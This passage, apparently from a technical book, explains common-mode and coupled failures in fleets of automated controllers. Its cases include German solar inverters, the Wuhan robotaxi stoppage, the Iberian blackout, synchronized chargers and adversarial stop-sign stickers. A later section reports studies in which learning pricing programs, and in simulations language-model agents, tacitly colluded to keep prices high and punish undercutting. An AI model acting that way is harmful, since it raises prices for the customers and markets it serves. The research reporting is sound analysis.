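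The EU AI Act treats some learned safety components as high-risk, including those used in road traffic, in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and in certain products, such as lifts, that already need an outside assessment. Providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, make the system accurate and robust, and design it so that people can oversee it, including by stopping it in a safe state. Singhal notes that organizations using these systems must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it.

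Most of these duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as energy supply and road traffic, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An ordinary hotel cooling valve probably falls outside both groups, because its failure would make guests uncomfortable but wouldn't normally endanger them.

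## The same fault in every device

Identical copies of a network have the same flaws, just as any proof about one copy applies to all of them. Engineers use the term common-mode failure when many devices fail together from a shared cause. A safety calculation that treats the failures as independent can badly underestimate how many devices will fail at once.

### A correlation of one in a thousand

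Suppose each of $N$ devices has a probability $p$ of failing on a given day. The average number of failures per day is $Np$, whether or not the failures are related. But the variation from day to day depends on the correlation $r$ between the failures of any two devices, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail on the same days.

Each device adds $p(1-p)$ to the variance of the total, and each device's correlation with each of the $N-1$ others adds $r$ times that amount:

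$$\text{Var}=Np(1-p)+N(N-1)\,r\,p(1-p)=Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)r]$$

With a million devices and $p=0.0001$, the average is 100 failures a day. If the devices are independent, the standard deviation is 10, so the company would hardly ever see more than 140. If the correlation $r$ is only 0.001, the standard deviation is about 316. Nobody would notice such a weak correlation by comparing two devices, but its effect adds up over the roughly 500 billion pairs that a million devices form.

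Even the standard deviation says little about how bad a bad day can be. These three fleets all average 100 failures a day, and $r$ is about 0.001 in both of the fleets with a shared fault:

| Fleet | Failures on an ordinary day | Failures on a bad day | Frequency of bad days |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Independent devices | 100 | None stands out | Never |
| Shared fault that disables 1% of devices | 90 | 10,000 | Once in 1,000 days |
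| Shared fault that disables every device | 100 | 1,000,000 | Once in 10 million days |

If the shared fault disables 1% of devices, a year of logs has a 69% chance of containing no bad day. Until a bad day comes, the fleet looks like a slightly more reliable set of independent devices.

Correlation also limits how much a company can learn from a large fleet. For estimating a failure rate, $N$ devices with correlation $r$ provide only as much information as $N/[1+(N-1)r]$ independent ones, which is about 1,000 here. Adding devices can never raise that number above $1/r$.

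Backups have the same weakness. The probability that a device and its backup both fail is $p^2+r\,p(1-p)$. With the same values of $p$ and $r$, that is 11 times what it would be if the failures were independent.

### What the devices share

A shared fault causes simultaneous failures only if something triggers it in many places at once. Cameras that judge lighters by brightness would fail when a factory replaces its lamps, and factories do that on different days, so the failures would come one factory at a time. But a heatwave or a bad update can affect thousands of devices on the same afternoon.

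| Shared cause | How it acts | Devices at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the trained parameters) | The same input produces the same mistake | Every copy of the model |
| Training data | Separately trained models learn the same wrong cue | All models trained on those records |
| Sensor parts | A batch of sensors drifts or fogs up in the same conditions | Every device with that part, whatever its model |
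| Thresholds | Devices switch off or change mode at the same reading | Every device that follows the rule |
| Updates | A faulty file arrives almost everywhere within hours | Every device on the update channel |
| Cloud services | Devices lose a login, a map or remote help together | Every device that depends on the service |

Replacing the model fixes only some shared faults. Two competing manufacturers could train different networks on different data and still buy their temperature sensors from the same factory. The Verkada breach exposed 150,000 cameras because they all depended on one company, and different models would not have prevented it.

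Attackers can also create a trigger by altering an input to make a model fail, which is called an adversarial input. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a road-sign classifier misread it in about 85% of video frames from a moving car. An attacker could buy one device, find a pattern that makes it fail, and use that pattern against every copy. The failure rate in ordinary use doesn't measure this risk, because the attacker chooses an input that might never occur naturally.

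Giving the devices different weights provides only limited protection against shared faults. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that images altered to fool one network often fooled networks with different designs or training data.

### The German 50.2 Hz problem

One of the best-documented cases of a shared threshold involved solar inverters that used no AI. Inverters convert the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. The frequency of Europe's grid is normally 50 Hz. It rises when generators produce more power than customers use and falls when they produce less.

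According to Döring, who worked at the consulting firm Ecofys, rules introduced in 2005 and 2006 required small German generators to disconnect immediately if the grid frequency reached 50.2 Hz. DNV's *The German 50.2 Hz problem* calls the rule appropriate in itself, because it stops excess generation until the grid's own controls can recover. There was also too little solar power at the time for the rule to matter much.

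By 2012, Germany had about 31 gigawatts of solar capacity, roughly 70% of it on the low-voltage network. BMWi's *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economics ministry, reports that about 9 gigawatts could have shut down abruptly on a sunny day. The reserve for the whole connected European grid could cover a loss of only 3 gigawatts. If the inverters had shut down 9 gigawatts in response to a surplus of 2, they would have created a shortage of 7. Döring gives a worst case of 14 gigawatts.

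The sudden loss of solar power would have pushed the frequency down towards another shared threshold. BMWi explains that wind farms, biomass plants and other generators with a combined capacity of 27 gigawatts would disconnect at 49.5 Hz, which could have made the fall much larger. If the grid recovered, all the inverters could reconnect at once and push the frequency back over the limit.

The frequency in Germany had already reached 50.2 Hz during Italy's blackout in 2003 and a European grid failure in 2006, but both happened at night, when solar panels produce nothing. The predicted collapse never occurred, so the evidence for it comes from calculations. The inverters' response was not in doubt, because the rules required it.

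DNV points out that testing inverters one at a time could not have revealed the problem. An inverter that disconnected at 50.2 Hz passed its test. Engineers needed a model of the whole grid to see what would happen when hundreds of thousands of inverters all disconnected at that frequency.

### A graded response

*Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* estimated in 2011 that about 315,000 existing solar installations needed changes. Most required a visit, because remote maintenance was often possible only for systems much larger than 100 kilowatts. Technicians could manage 8,500 to 11,000 a month, so the work would take about three years. The estimated cost was €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €560 per installation. Döring gives a higher total, about 400,000 installations.

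New inverters had to follow a different rule from January 2012. Instead of switching off at 50.2 Hz, they reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises. The German standard sets the reduction at 40% per hertz:

$$P(f)=P_0\,[1-0.4\,(f-50.2)],\qquad 50.2\le f\le 51.5$$

Here $P_0$ is the inverter's output when the frequency passes 50.2 Hz. At 50.3 Hz, inverters producing 9 gigawatts would cut their output by 0.36 gigawatts, whereas the old rule would have removed all 9. At 50.7 Hz, they would cut it by 1.8 gigawatts. They disconnect completely only above 51.5 Hz.

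Many older inverters could not follow this curve. The ordinance on repairing them, *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes* (Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Technologie, 2012), allowed fixed cut-offs if a gradual response would have meant replacing the inverter. It spread these cut-offs evenly across the affected capacity, at values such as 50.3, 50.4 and so on up to 51 Hz. If 9 gigawatts were split equally among those eight values, each step would remove about 1.1 gigawatts, well within the European reserve. The inverters also had to wait at least 30 seconds before reconnecting. Owners were exempt if even this change required a new inverter.

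The ordinance set deadlines from August 2013 to December 2014, with the largest systems first. pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (August 2014) reported that the retrofit had reached 200,000 installations. The work had fallen behind schedule because it involved grid operators, owners, installers and manufacturers.

Only the fixed cut-offs made the devices different. Inverters on the curve all follow one rule, but their combined response is now gradual. Uniform behaviour can therefore be safe if it remains safe when every device does it at once. According to Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability*, the gradual response has been mandatory across Europe since 2018 and has already helped stabilize the grid.

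ENTSO-E (2013), the association of European grid operators, warned that a single frequency threshold in many devices can endanger the whole system. Learned controllers can have the same problem in the ordinary code around them. The hotel controller returns to rule-based control when its violation rate reaches 60%. If a million buildings used that limit, a heatwave could make many of them switch to rule-based control on the same afternoon.

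### The robotaxi stoppage in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads across Wuhan, China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 taxis had stopped, in a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The police reported no injuries, although online videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped taxis from behind.

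*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. The doors could open, but the passenger stayed inside because of the traffic. After about half an hour, the passenger received an automated message in the car attributing the problem to a "network issue." The 20-minute trip took nearly two hours.

Very little is certain about the cause. The police gave a preliminary finding of "system failure," a term too broad to identify the fault. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with the company's servers than suffered a failure in their driving software. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese technology column 数智研究社, states that a lost connection triggered a rule that made the cars stop in place, but gives no source. When FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启*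 (2026) appeared in September, Baidu still had not disclosed what went wrong.

If the connection did fail, the Wuhan stoppage resembles the German case and the San Francisco blackout, because a response that may be sensible for one device becomes dangerous when many devices give it at once. The fault would then lie in a shared service and a shared rule, and retraining the driving model would not fix it. If a software fault inside the cars caused the stoppage, a better connection would not have helped. The simultaneous stops are strong evidence of a common cause, but they don't show which of these it was.

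Chinese regulators responded within two weeks. CGTN's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026) reports that on 14 April three ministries launched a nationwide campaign for local authorities to inspect their own driverless vehicle programmes. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that regulators had also stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves under set conditions without a person ready to take over. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), which carried that story, adds that Baidu's Wuhan service was suspended while local authorities investigated. Two competitors, Pony AI and WeRide, said their existing services were operating normally.

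The national review ended in late June, and some cities then resumed issuing permits, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). By August, passengers could hail Baidu's cars in a few outlying parts of Wuhan. FintecDaily describes this as a limited restart that avoided the busiest roads.

China also approved a mandatory safety standard for automated driving on 30 July, which takes effect in July 2027. It requires a Level 4 car that can't continue driving to try to reach a safe place where it won't obstruct traffic, according to 唐's *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标* (2026). Such a rule addresses how the car stops, whatever the original fault was. Work on the standard had begun in 2025, according to 央视新闻's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), so the Wuhan incident did not prompt it.

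### Do separately built models fail independently?

One way to protect against shared faults is to have several teams build the same system separately. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea with 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. Students at two universities wrote the versions independently from the same specification. The researchers ran each version on a million test inputs.

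Individually, the versions failed on fewer than one input in 1,000 on average. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if their failures had been independent. Some programmers had made the same mistake, while others had made different mistakes that happened to affect the same difficult cases.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained a year earlier why this should happen. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input $x$. If two teams work without any contact, the probability that both versions fail on a random input is

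$$\mathbb{E}[\theta(X)^2]=p^2+\text{Var}(\theta(X))$$

where $p$ is the average failure probability. This equals $p^2$ only if every input is equally difficult. For example, imagine that 99% of inputs never cause a failure, and each version fails on a tenth of the rest. Each version's failure rate is 0.1%, so independence would predict a joint failure once in a million inputs. The true rate is once in 10,000, although neither team copied anything from the other.

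Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later showed that different methods can do better than this, because different inputs may be difficult for each. A camera and an ultrasonic sensor are unlikely to have trouble with exactly the same parts, whereas two cameras from different companies probably will.

Neural networks raise the same problem. Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann proposed a measure of shared errors in 2020. It compares $c$, how often two models are both right or both wrong, with $c_0$, how often this would happen by chance given their accuracies:

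$$\kappa=\frac{c-c_0}{1-c_0}$$

If two inspection cameras are each 95% accurate and their errors are independent, $c_0$ is 90.5%. If they are instead both right or both wrong on 98% of parts, $\kappa$ is 0.79. They would then both be wrong on 4% of parts, so the second camera would catch only a fifth of the first one's mistakes, compared with 95% if their errors were independent. When two models are equally accurate, $\kappa$ equals the correlation $r$ used for the fleet.

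The researchers found that image networks with quite different designs made very similar errors. Raphael Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues reported in 2021 that models' errors became less correlated as their training methods diverged, especially when the models learned from different data. Changing only a network's design or its random starting values may therefore do little to prevent shared errors. In the factory where the lamp predicted defects better than visible cracks did, ten separately trained cameras could all learn to use the lamp.

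Large language models also tend to make the same mistakes. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 of them and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found in 2025 that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as their abilities improved. These results don't measure the correlation for small bearing models or valve controllers, which train on narrower data, but they are a good reason not to assume that products from different manufacturers make independent errors.

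### Diversity or one good patch

Using different models makes very large failures less likely, but it does not reduce the average number of failures unless the models also check one another. If the company divides its million devices equally among ten models, and failures are correlated only within each group, the standard deviation of daily failures falls from 316 to about 100. The average remains 100 a day if all ten models are equally good.

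The ten models may not be equally reliable. If the best fails at a rate of 0.0001 and the other nine fail twice as often, the average number of failures in a fleet of a million devices rises from 100 to 190. Each model also needs its own tests and proofs, and gathers only a tenth of the fleet's data. Using more models also makes it more likely that at least one has a serious flaw. If each has an independent 5% chance of one, that probability is 40%.

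The expected number of devices with a serious flaw is 50,000 whether the company uses one model or ten. With one model, there is a 5% chance that the whole fleet has the flaw. With ten independent models, a flaw in part of the fleet is much more likely, but a flaw in the whole fleet is extremely unlikely. Using ten models is worthwhile if harm rises sharply with the number of failures, as it does when a grid has 3 gigawatts of reserve and loses 9. It helps much less with cameras that inspect lighters, where twice as many missed cracks do roughly twice the harm.

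Supporters of a uniform fleet can reply that one patch repairs every device. This argument is strong when mistakes cause little harm and the devices can still receive updates. A company that discovers its cameras are relying on brightness can retrain one model and send it to all of them, while a company with ten models has to investigate all ten. Releasing the patch in stages also limits the damage if it is faulty.

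A patch is less useful when the failure is fast or disables the device. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update for Windows computers after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million machines had already crashed. Many couldn't run long enough to download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. The German inverters would have disconnected almost instantly, and changing their settings took years.

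Remote updates could have made the German repair much faster, but they would also have given all the inverters another shared cause of failure. A company that can repair every device in an hour can also break them all that quickly, as can anyone who takes over its update system. Clean Energy Wire reports a warning from Germany's information security agency that a new solar law could leave the energy supply open to Chinese interference, because many of the inverters come from China.

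Designers can keep one main model and make its backup different. A simple rule-based controller shares no weights or training data with the network it replaces, and it can run without a cloud connection. Designers can also give devices slightly different switching thresholds or random delays before they restart. These measures are often far cheaper than training and testing ten networks. The backup needs its own sensor, however, because two controllers that read the same faulty thermometer will both hold the room at the wrong temperature.

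## Controllers that interact through a shared grid, road or market

The German inverters were dangerous because they all had the same threshold. Devices can also disturb one another when each has a sensible rule of its own, because one device's action changes what the others sense. Engineers call this link coupling, and it can run through the voltage on a power line, the gap between two cars or the price of electricity. Coupling can produce results that nobody chose, even when every device works as designed.

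### How many voltage controllers are too many

Solar inverters can steady the voltage on a power line by absorbing reactive power, which lowers the local voltage, or supplying it, which raises the voltage. Reactive power flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without delivering energy.

Suppose $N$ inverters measure the same voltage, and a sunny afternoon would hold it $d$ volts above target if none of them acted. At each step, every inverter replaces its old correction with a new one of $k$ units per volt of error, and each unit moves the voltage by $X$ volts. If the error is now $e_t$, the next error is

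$$e_{t+1}=d-NkX\,e_t$$

The voltage is at rest when the error is $e^*=d/(1+NkX)$, because the formula then returns the same number. Subtracting this resting point from both sides gives

$$e_{t+1}-e^*=-NkX\,(e_t-e^*)$$

So each step multiplies the distance from the resting point by $-NkX$. The minus sign means that the voltage overshoots to the other side every time. The swings shrink if $NkX$ is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. If $kX$ is one millionth, the limit is a million inverters. With $d$ at 10 volts, the error develops like this:

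| Inverters | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Resting point |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500,000 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1,200,000 | 10 | −2 | 12.4 | −4.9 | 15.9 | 4.5 |

The inverters in the last row are identical to those in the first. A test of one inverter alone would show it to be extremely stable, because its own $kX$ is a millionth of the limit.

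On real power lines, each inverter affects nearby voltages more than distant ones. Zhu and Liu (2015), in *Fast Local Voltage Control under Limited Reactive Power*, prove a general condition that reduces to $NkX<1$ when every inverter has the same effect everywhere. They also simulated a small network with controllers at 15 points. With the standard rule, the voltages kept swinging between two states. The swings probably stopped growing because each inverter can supply only a limited amount of reactive power.

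Voltage is local, so probably only hundreds of inverters affect the voltage at any given point, and each accounts for far more than a millionth of the total effect. Millions of devices can affect the same quantity only if it is shared widely, as grid frequency is.

Zhu and Liu expect larger networks and longer lines to be more prone to instability. *Real-Time Local Volt/VAR Control Under External Disturbances with High PV Penetration* (2017) adds that inverters near the end of a long rural line need lower gains than the rest. A manufacturer that ships every inverter with the same gain $k$ therefore makes instability more likely on long rural lines, although the same setting may work well in a city.

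### Thermostats and car chargers that start together

Devices can cause trouble by acting at the same time, even if they don't react to one another. Suppose 1,000 heat pumps each run a third of the time. If their timing is unrelated, about 333 run at any moment. If all their owners schedule a warmer house for 6 am, all 1,000 run at once and demand triples.

Zachary Lee and Max Zhang of Cornell University studied this effect using data that Ecobee smart thermostat owners volunteered. In their example, reported by Industrial News, hundreds of homes with thermostats set for 6 am produce a peak at 6:05, about an hour before winter daylight in New York. Each thermostat saves energy by letting its house cool overnight, but together the schedules make peak demand nearly 50% worse, according to IoT M2M Council's *Smart thermostats strain electricity grids*. The concern is what will happen as electric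 heating spreads. One of the researchers told Utility Dive that the problem had not yet arrived because relatively few homes had heat pumps.

In Britain, the *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require home and workplace car chargers to wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds before they start charging or change their rate. The chargers must also be able to delay by up to 1,800 seconds. Owners can cancel the delay, and it doesn't apply when a charger is adjusting its demand in direct response to a grid signal.

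The same regulations also make the delay more necessary, because they require new chargers to come with default charging hours outside the weekday peaks (8 to 11 am and 4 to 10 pm). These defaults keep charging away from the busiest hours, but they also make many chargers likely to start at 10 pm.

If a million chargers at 7 kilowatts each started together, demand would jump by 7 gigawatts within seconds. Spread over 600 seconds, it rises by 0.7 gigawatts a minute, which gives power stations time to respond. But the random delay barely affects the final level. If each device runs for a time $D$ and the starts are spread evenly over a time $W$, the largest share running at once is

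$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{D}{W}\right)$$

A car that needs three hours to charge will still be drawing power when the last charger starts ten minutes later, so demand still reaches 7 gigawatts. Halving that peak would mean spreading the starts over six hours. The rule reduces sudden jumps in demand, but the grid needs another measure to deal with high peaks.

The UK Government's draft *Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026* would extend the delay to home batteries and several kinds of electric heating. Owners could still cancel the delay, but it would apply again at the next use. A consultation on the draft closed in February 2026, and the manufacturers' association BEAMA (2026) responded that the regulations could not be implemented in their current form.

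### Braking that grows along a line of cars

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. When the car in front slows, the follower takes a moment to react. By then the gap has shrunk, so the follower has to slow down more than the car in front did to restore it. The next car back then has to respond to a larger drop in speed.

If each car amplifies the dip by 10%, a drop of 2 miles per hour becomes one of about 13 after 20 cars and 35 after 30. With voltage, the number of devices multiplies the gain. Here it is an exponent, so a small flaw in each car matters far sooner:

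$$\text{dip after } n \text{ cars}=2\times1.1^{\,n}$$

George Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 car models with adaptive cruise control. They collected data from more than 1,200 miles of driving, fitted a mathematical model to each car and found that all seven amplified changes in the speed of the car ahead. Each car kept a safe distance from the one ahead, so its driver would have no reason to complain.

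Human drivers do the same thing. In 2008, Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues asked 22 people to drive around a circular track at a steady speed, and a traffic jam formed with no obstacle. In a similar experiment ten years later, Raphael Stern and colleagues showed that one automated car among about 20 human drivers could smooth out the waves. The arithmetic above suggests why so few automated cars are needed. A car that passes on only half of each dip offsets seven cars that each amplify it by 10%, since $0.5\times1.1^7\approx0.97$.

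In the largest test of this idea, in November 2022, a research group called CIRCLES drove 100 cars with modified cruise control on Interstate 24 near Nashville during the morning rush hour. The group had trained a controller by reinforcement learning in simulations that replayed traffic recorded on the same highway. The controller used the car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them to adjust the settings of the ordinary cruise control.

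The reward had to balance fuel, comfort and a reasonable gap. When fuel dominated the reward, the simulated cars learned to stop in the middle of the highway, much as a cooling controller rewarded only for saving energy learns to shut its valve. The researchers added limits on the gap. They also included part of the coupling between cars in the reward by penalizing the fuel use of the human drivers behind each controlled car, so that it could not save fuel by making them burn more.

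Cameras above the highway recorded the surrounding traffic, and the researchers used the cars' movements to estimate that those near the controlled cars used about 15% to 20% less energy. They did not measure fuel use directly, and rush-hour traffic varies so much that it is hard to know what would have happened without the 100 controlled cars. The result is still encouraging because the controllers had trained one at a time in simulation, yet seemed to help when many drove at once.

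### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

The power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes it as Europe's worst blackout in more than two decades and the first there caused by excessive voltage.

Many Spanish solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, as Spanish rules allowed. For example, if a plant absorbs 20 units for every 100 megawatts it produces, a 500-megawatt fall in output means it absorbs 100 fewer units, and the voltage rises. A plant that disconnects stops absorbing reactive power completely. Protective switches disconnect plants when the voltage gets too high, so one disconnection can cause another.

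Large renewable plants had reduced their output by about 500 megawatts in the minute before the collapse. Then, at 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 megawatts more disconnected across several provinces in the next two seconds. By 12:33:21, the last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

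A simple model shows why a cascade like this can stay small for years and then take everything. If each disconnected plant pushes an average of $m$ others over their limits, one initial failure leads to a total of

$$1+m+m^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-m}$$

plants, provided $m$ is below 1. That is two plants if $m$ is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. Once $m$ reaches 1, nothing in the model stops the cascade until it runs out of plants. Spain allowed voltages of up to 435 kilovolts on its main network, while some plants had to stay connected only up to that same voltage. With so little room between normal operation and disconnection, $m$ was probably high. The investigators' simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

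The emergency systems activated as intended, but they were designed for power shortages. They disconnect customers when the frequency falls, which does not lower an excessive voltage.

The blackout only partly shows how devices that work correctly can cause a bad result. The plants with a fixed ratio followed the rules, but some others had protective switches set to trip below the required voltage, and several conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than they should have. Small rooftop systems also disconnected, and grid operators could not see most of them. The investigators found no single root cause.

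None of the blackout's causes involved a learned controller, and the problem wasn't too much automation either, since some important equipment had no automatic control at all. At 12:32, only about 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, was connected. Operators had to connect the rest by hand and ran out of time.

The investigators recommend controlling the reactors automatically and having generators respond to voltage instead of keeping a fixed ratio. Both changes should help, but each generator that starts responding to voltage adds to $NkX$, so the grid operator needs to choose the gains based on the whole fleet.

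Prices can also set off this kind of disturbance. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) mentions solar plants that cut their output rapidly after prices turn negative. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, notes that changes in market schedules on the hour have contributed to past oscillations.

### Pricing programs that learned to keep prices high

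Controllers that buy and sell affect each other through the price, because each sale changes what others can earn. Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that very simple learning programs can use this to keep prices high.

Their programs used Q-learning, the algorithm that Orseau and Armstrong proved to be safely interruptible. Each program keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run profit from charging price $a$ in situation $s$. After each sale it updates one entry:

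$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,Q(s,a)+\eta\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

The bracket is the Q-learning target given earlier, with profit as the reward $r$, and $\eta$ sets how far the estimate moves towards it. Suppose the old estimate is 10, the profit is 1 and the highest estimate for the new situation is 9. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.95 and $\eta$ is 0.15, the bracket is 9.55 and the estimate falls to about 9.93. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but early in training it often tries a random one.

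In the main experiment, two programs sold competing products and chose among 15 prices in each period. The situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so each table covered 225 situations and had 3,375 entries. At four bytes per entry, a table takes less than 14 kilobytes and would fit on a microcontroller. The programs could not communicate, and their code contained nothing about cooperation.

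Each product cost 1 to make. Ordinary competition would have led to a price of about 1.47, while two firms acting as a monopoly would have charged about 1.92. On a scale where competitive profits are 0% and monopoly profits are 100%, the programs' profits were typically between 70% and 90%.

High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. Its rival cut its own price in response, and over the next several periods both prices returned to roughly their earlier levels. The price war usually made the original cut unprofitable. The programs had therefore learned, without any agreement, to punish undercutting, which is how human cartels keep prices high. Competition law in most countries depends on finding an agreement or some form of contact, so it may not cover this case.

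More competitors made high prices harder to sustain. The average fell from 85% of the scale with two programs to 64% with three and 56% with four.

### Petrol stations, and doubts about the experiments

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues used sudden shifts in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals, to infer which stations had bought it.

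Where two stations competed and both appeared to have adopted the software, profit margins rose by about 28%, according to the 2020 version of the study. The increase began roughly a year after both had adopted it, which would fit programs that slowly learned not to undercut each other. Margins did not rise where only one of the two competitors appeared to have adopted the software, or at stations with no competitor nearby.

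Better demand forecasting does not easily explain this pattern, because it should also benefit a station without competitors. But the researchers could not examine the software, so they could not tell whether it had learned to punish price cuts or followed a rule such as matching the price at the station across the road.

Critics of the experiments point first to the training time. Calvano and colleagues' programs took about 850,000 periods on average to settle, which is 97 years at one price change an hour and about eight years at one every five minutes. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel examined the algorithm in 2022 and concluded that there was no immediate reason for alarm.

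A company could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then meet unfamiliar rivals in the real market. Nicolas Eschenbaum and colleagues tested this in 2022 and found that programs consistently failed to keep prices high against rivals they had not trained with. Each had adapted to the behavior of its training partner. Collusion survived when the researchers restricted the programs to simpler strategies, so facing unfamiliar rivals does not fully prevent it.

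The results also depend on how the programs are designed. John Asker and colleagues found that prices fell close to the competitive level when the programs also used knowledge of how demand works to update their estimates for prices they had not charged. Real markets also have changing demand, new competitors and many more than 15 possible prices.

The training-time objection is weaker for language models, which are already trained when they enter a market. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) cites simulated markets in which agents that each behaved acceptably still settled on prices above the competitive level. The paper is a conceptual argument with no new experiments.

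### Batteries that hold back

A battery owner profits by buying electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. This narrows the gap between the two prices, which is good for customers but leaves less profit for the next battery owner.

Suppose the gap is €60 per megawatt-hour when no batteries trade, and each gigawatt-hour they store and resell in a day narrows it by €10. If they trade $q$ gigawatt-hours, their combined daily profit in thousands of euros is

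$$q\,(60-10q)$$

Total profit is highest, at €90,000, when 3 gigawatt-hours are traded. Two operators that each maximize their own profit would trade 2 gigawatt-hours each and earn €40,000 apiece. If both held back to 1.5 gigawatt-hours, they would earn €45,000 each, and the grid would get a quarter less storage. Either operator could then earn about €50,600 by raising its own trade to 2.25 gigawatt-hours, so they would keep holding back only if the other operator would retaliate.

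Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin tested this situation in 2023 with simple learning programs that operated batteries in a simulated market. The programs quickly began to make decisions that looked collusive, although each received only past prices and its own profits. Abada and Lambin attribute this partly to poor exploration, meaning that the programs hadn't tried enough alternatives to discover that competing would be profitable. A regulator would see the same high prices whether the cause was collusion or poor exploration, but if it was poor exploration, changing how the programs learn may be enough to fix the problem.

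The number of devices matters less here than the number of independent decision makers. A single home battery can't move the national price, so its controller has nothing to gain by trading less. A company that operates a million of them at 5 kilowatts each controls 5 gigawatts, which is enough to move the price, so it can gain by trading less. In the example, one operator would trade 3 gigawatt-hours, two would trade a total of 4, and ten would trade a total of about 5.5.

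Small independent devices have the opposite problem, because each one has a negligible effect on the price. If a million car chargers all respond to the same forecast of cheap electricity at 2 am, they will create a new peak in demand then, even though no program has learned to collude and every owner has followed good advice.

### Learning while others learn

The mathematical guarantees for Q-learning assume that the probability of each result stays the same whenever a controller takes the same action in the same situation. That assumption fails when several controllers learn at once, because each controller's behavior affects the others' results and changes as it learns.

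Suppose 1,000 chargers each choose between two hours of the night. The price in each hour is 10 cents plus 0.02 cents for every charger that uses it. On the first night they all choose the first hour, so it costs 30 cents and the second hour costs 10. They all switch to the second hour the next night because it was cheaper. This reverses the prices, so they all switch back. They always pay 30 cents, although an even split would cost everyone 20.

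Each charger's data were accurate when recorded, but went out of date because the other chargers had learned the same thing and changed their behaviour. This resembles the maintenance model whose repairs changed its own training log, except that here each controller's data also depend on how all the others have changed. Keeping a longer record may not help, because old entries describe how neighbours used to behave.

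Slower learning helps. If only a tenth of the chargers in the more expensive hour switch each night, the number in the first hour falls from 1,000 to 900, 810, 729, 656, 590 and then 531. After that, each hour stays within about 30 chargers of an even split.

Engineers can also train the controllers together in a simulation. In a method Ryan Lowe and colleagues published in 2017, the part of the software that evaluates actions during training receives every controller's observations and actions, so a change in one controller no longer looks like an unexplained change in the world. After training, each controller uses only its own sensors. But the simulation has to include the kinds of controllers they will meet in use, because a building controller trained with 50 copies of itself may behave differently beside a competitor's product.

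### What the remedies can and cannot fix

Random delays can do more than spread out starting times. If each inverter in the voltage example had only a 30% chance of updating at each step, the fleet as a whole would move about 30% of the way to its new correction. Zhu and Liu analyse a version in which every inverter moves only part of the way. For a fraction $\alpha$, the number that multiplies the distance from the resting point changes from $-NkX$ to

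$$1-\alpha\,(1+NkX)$$

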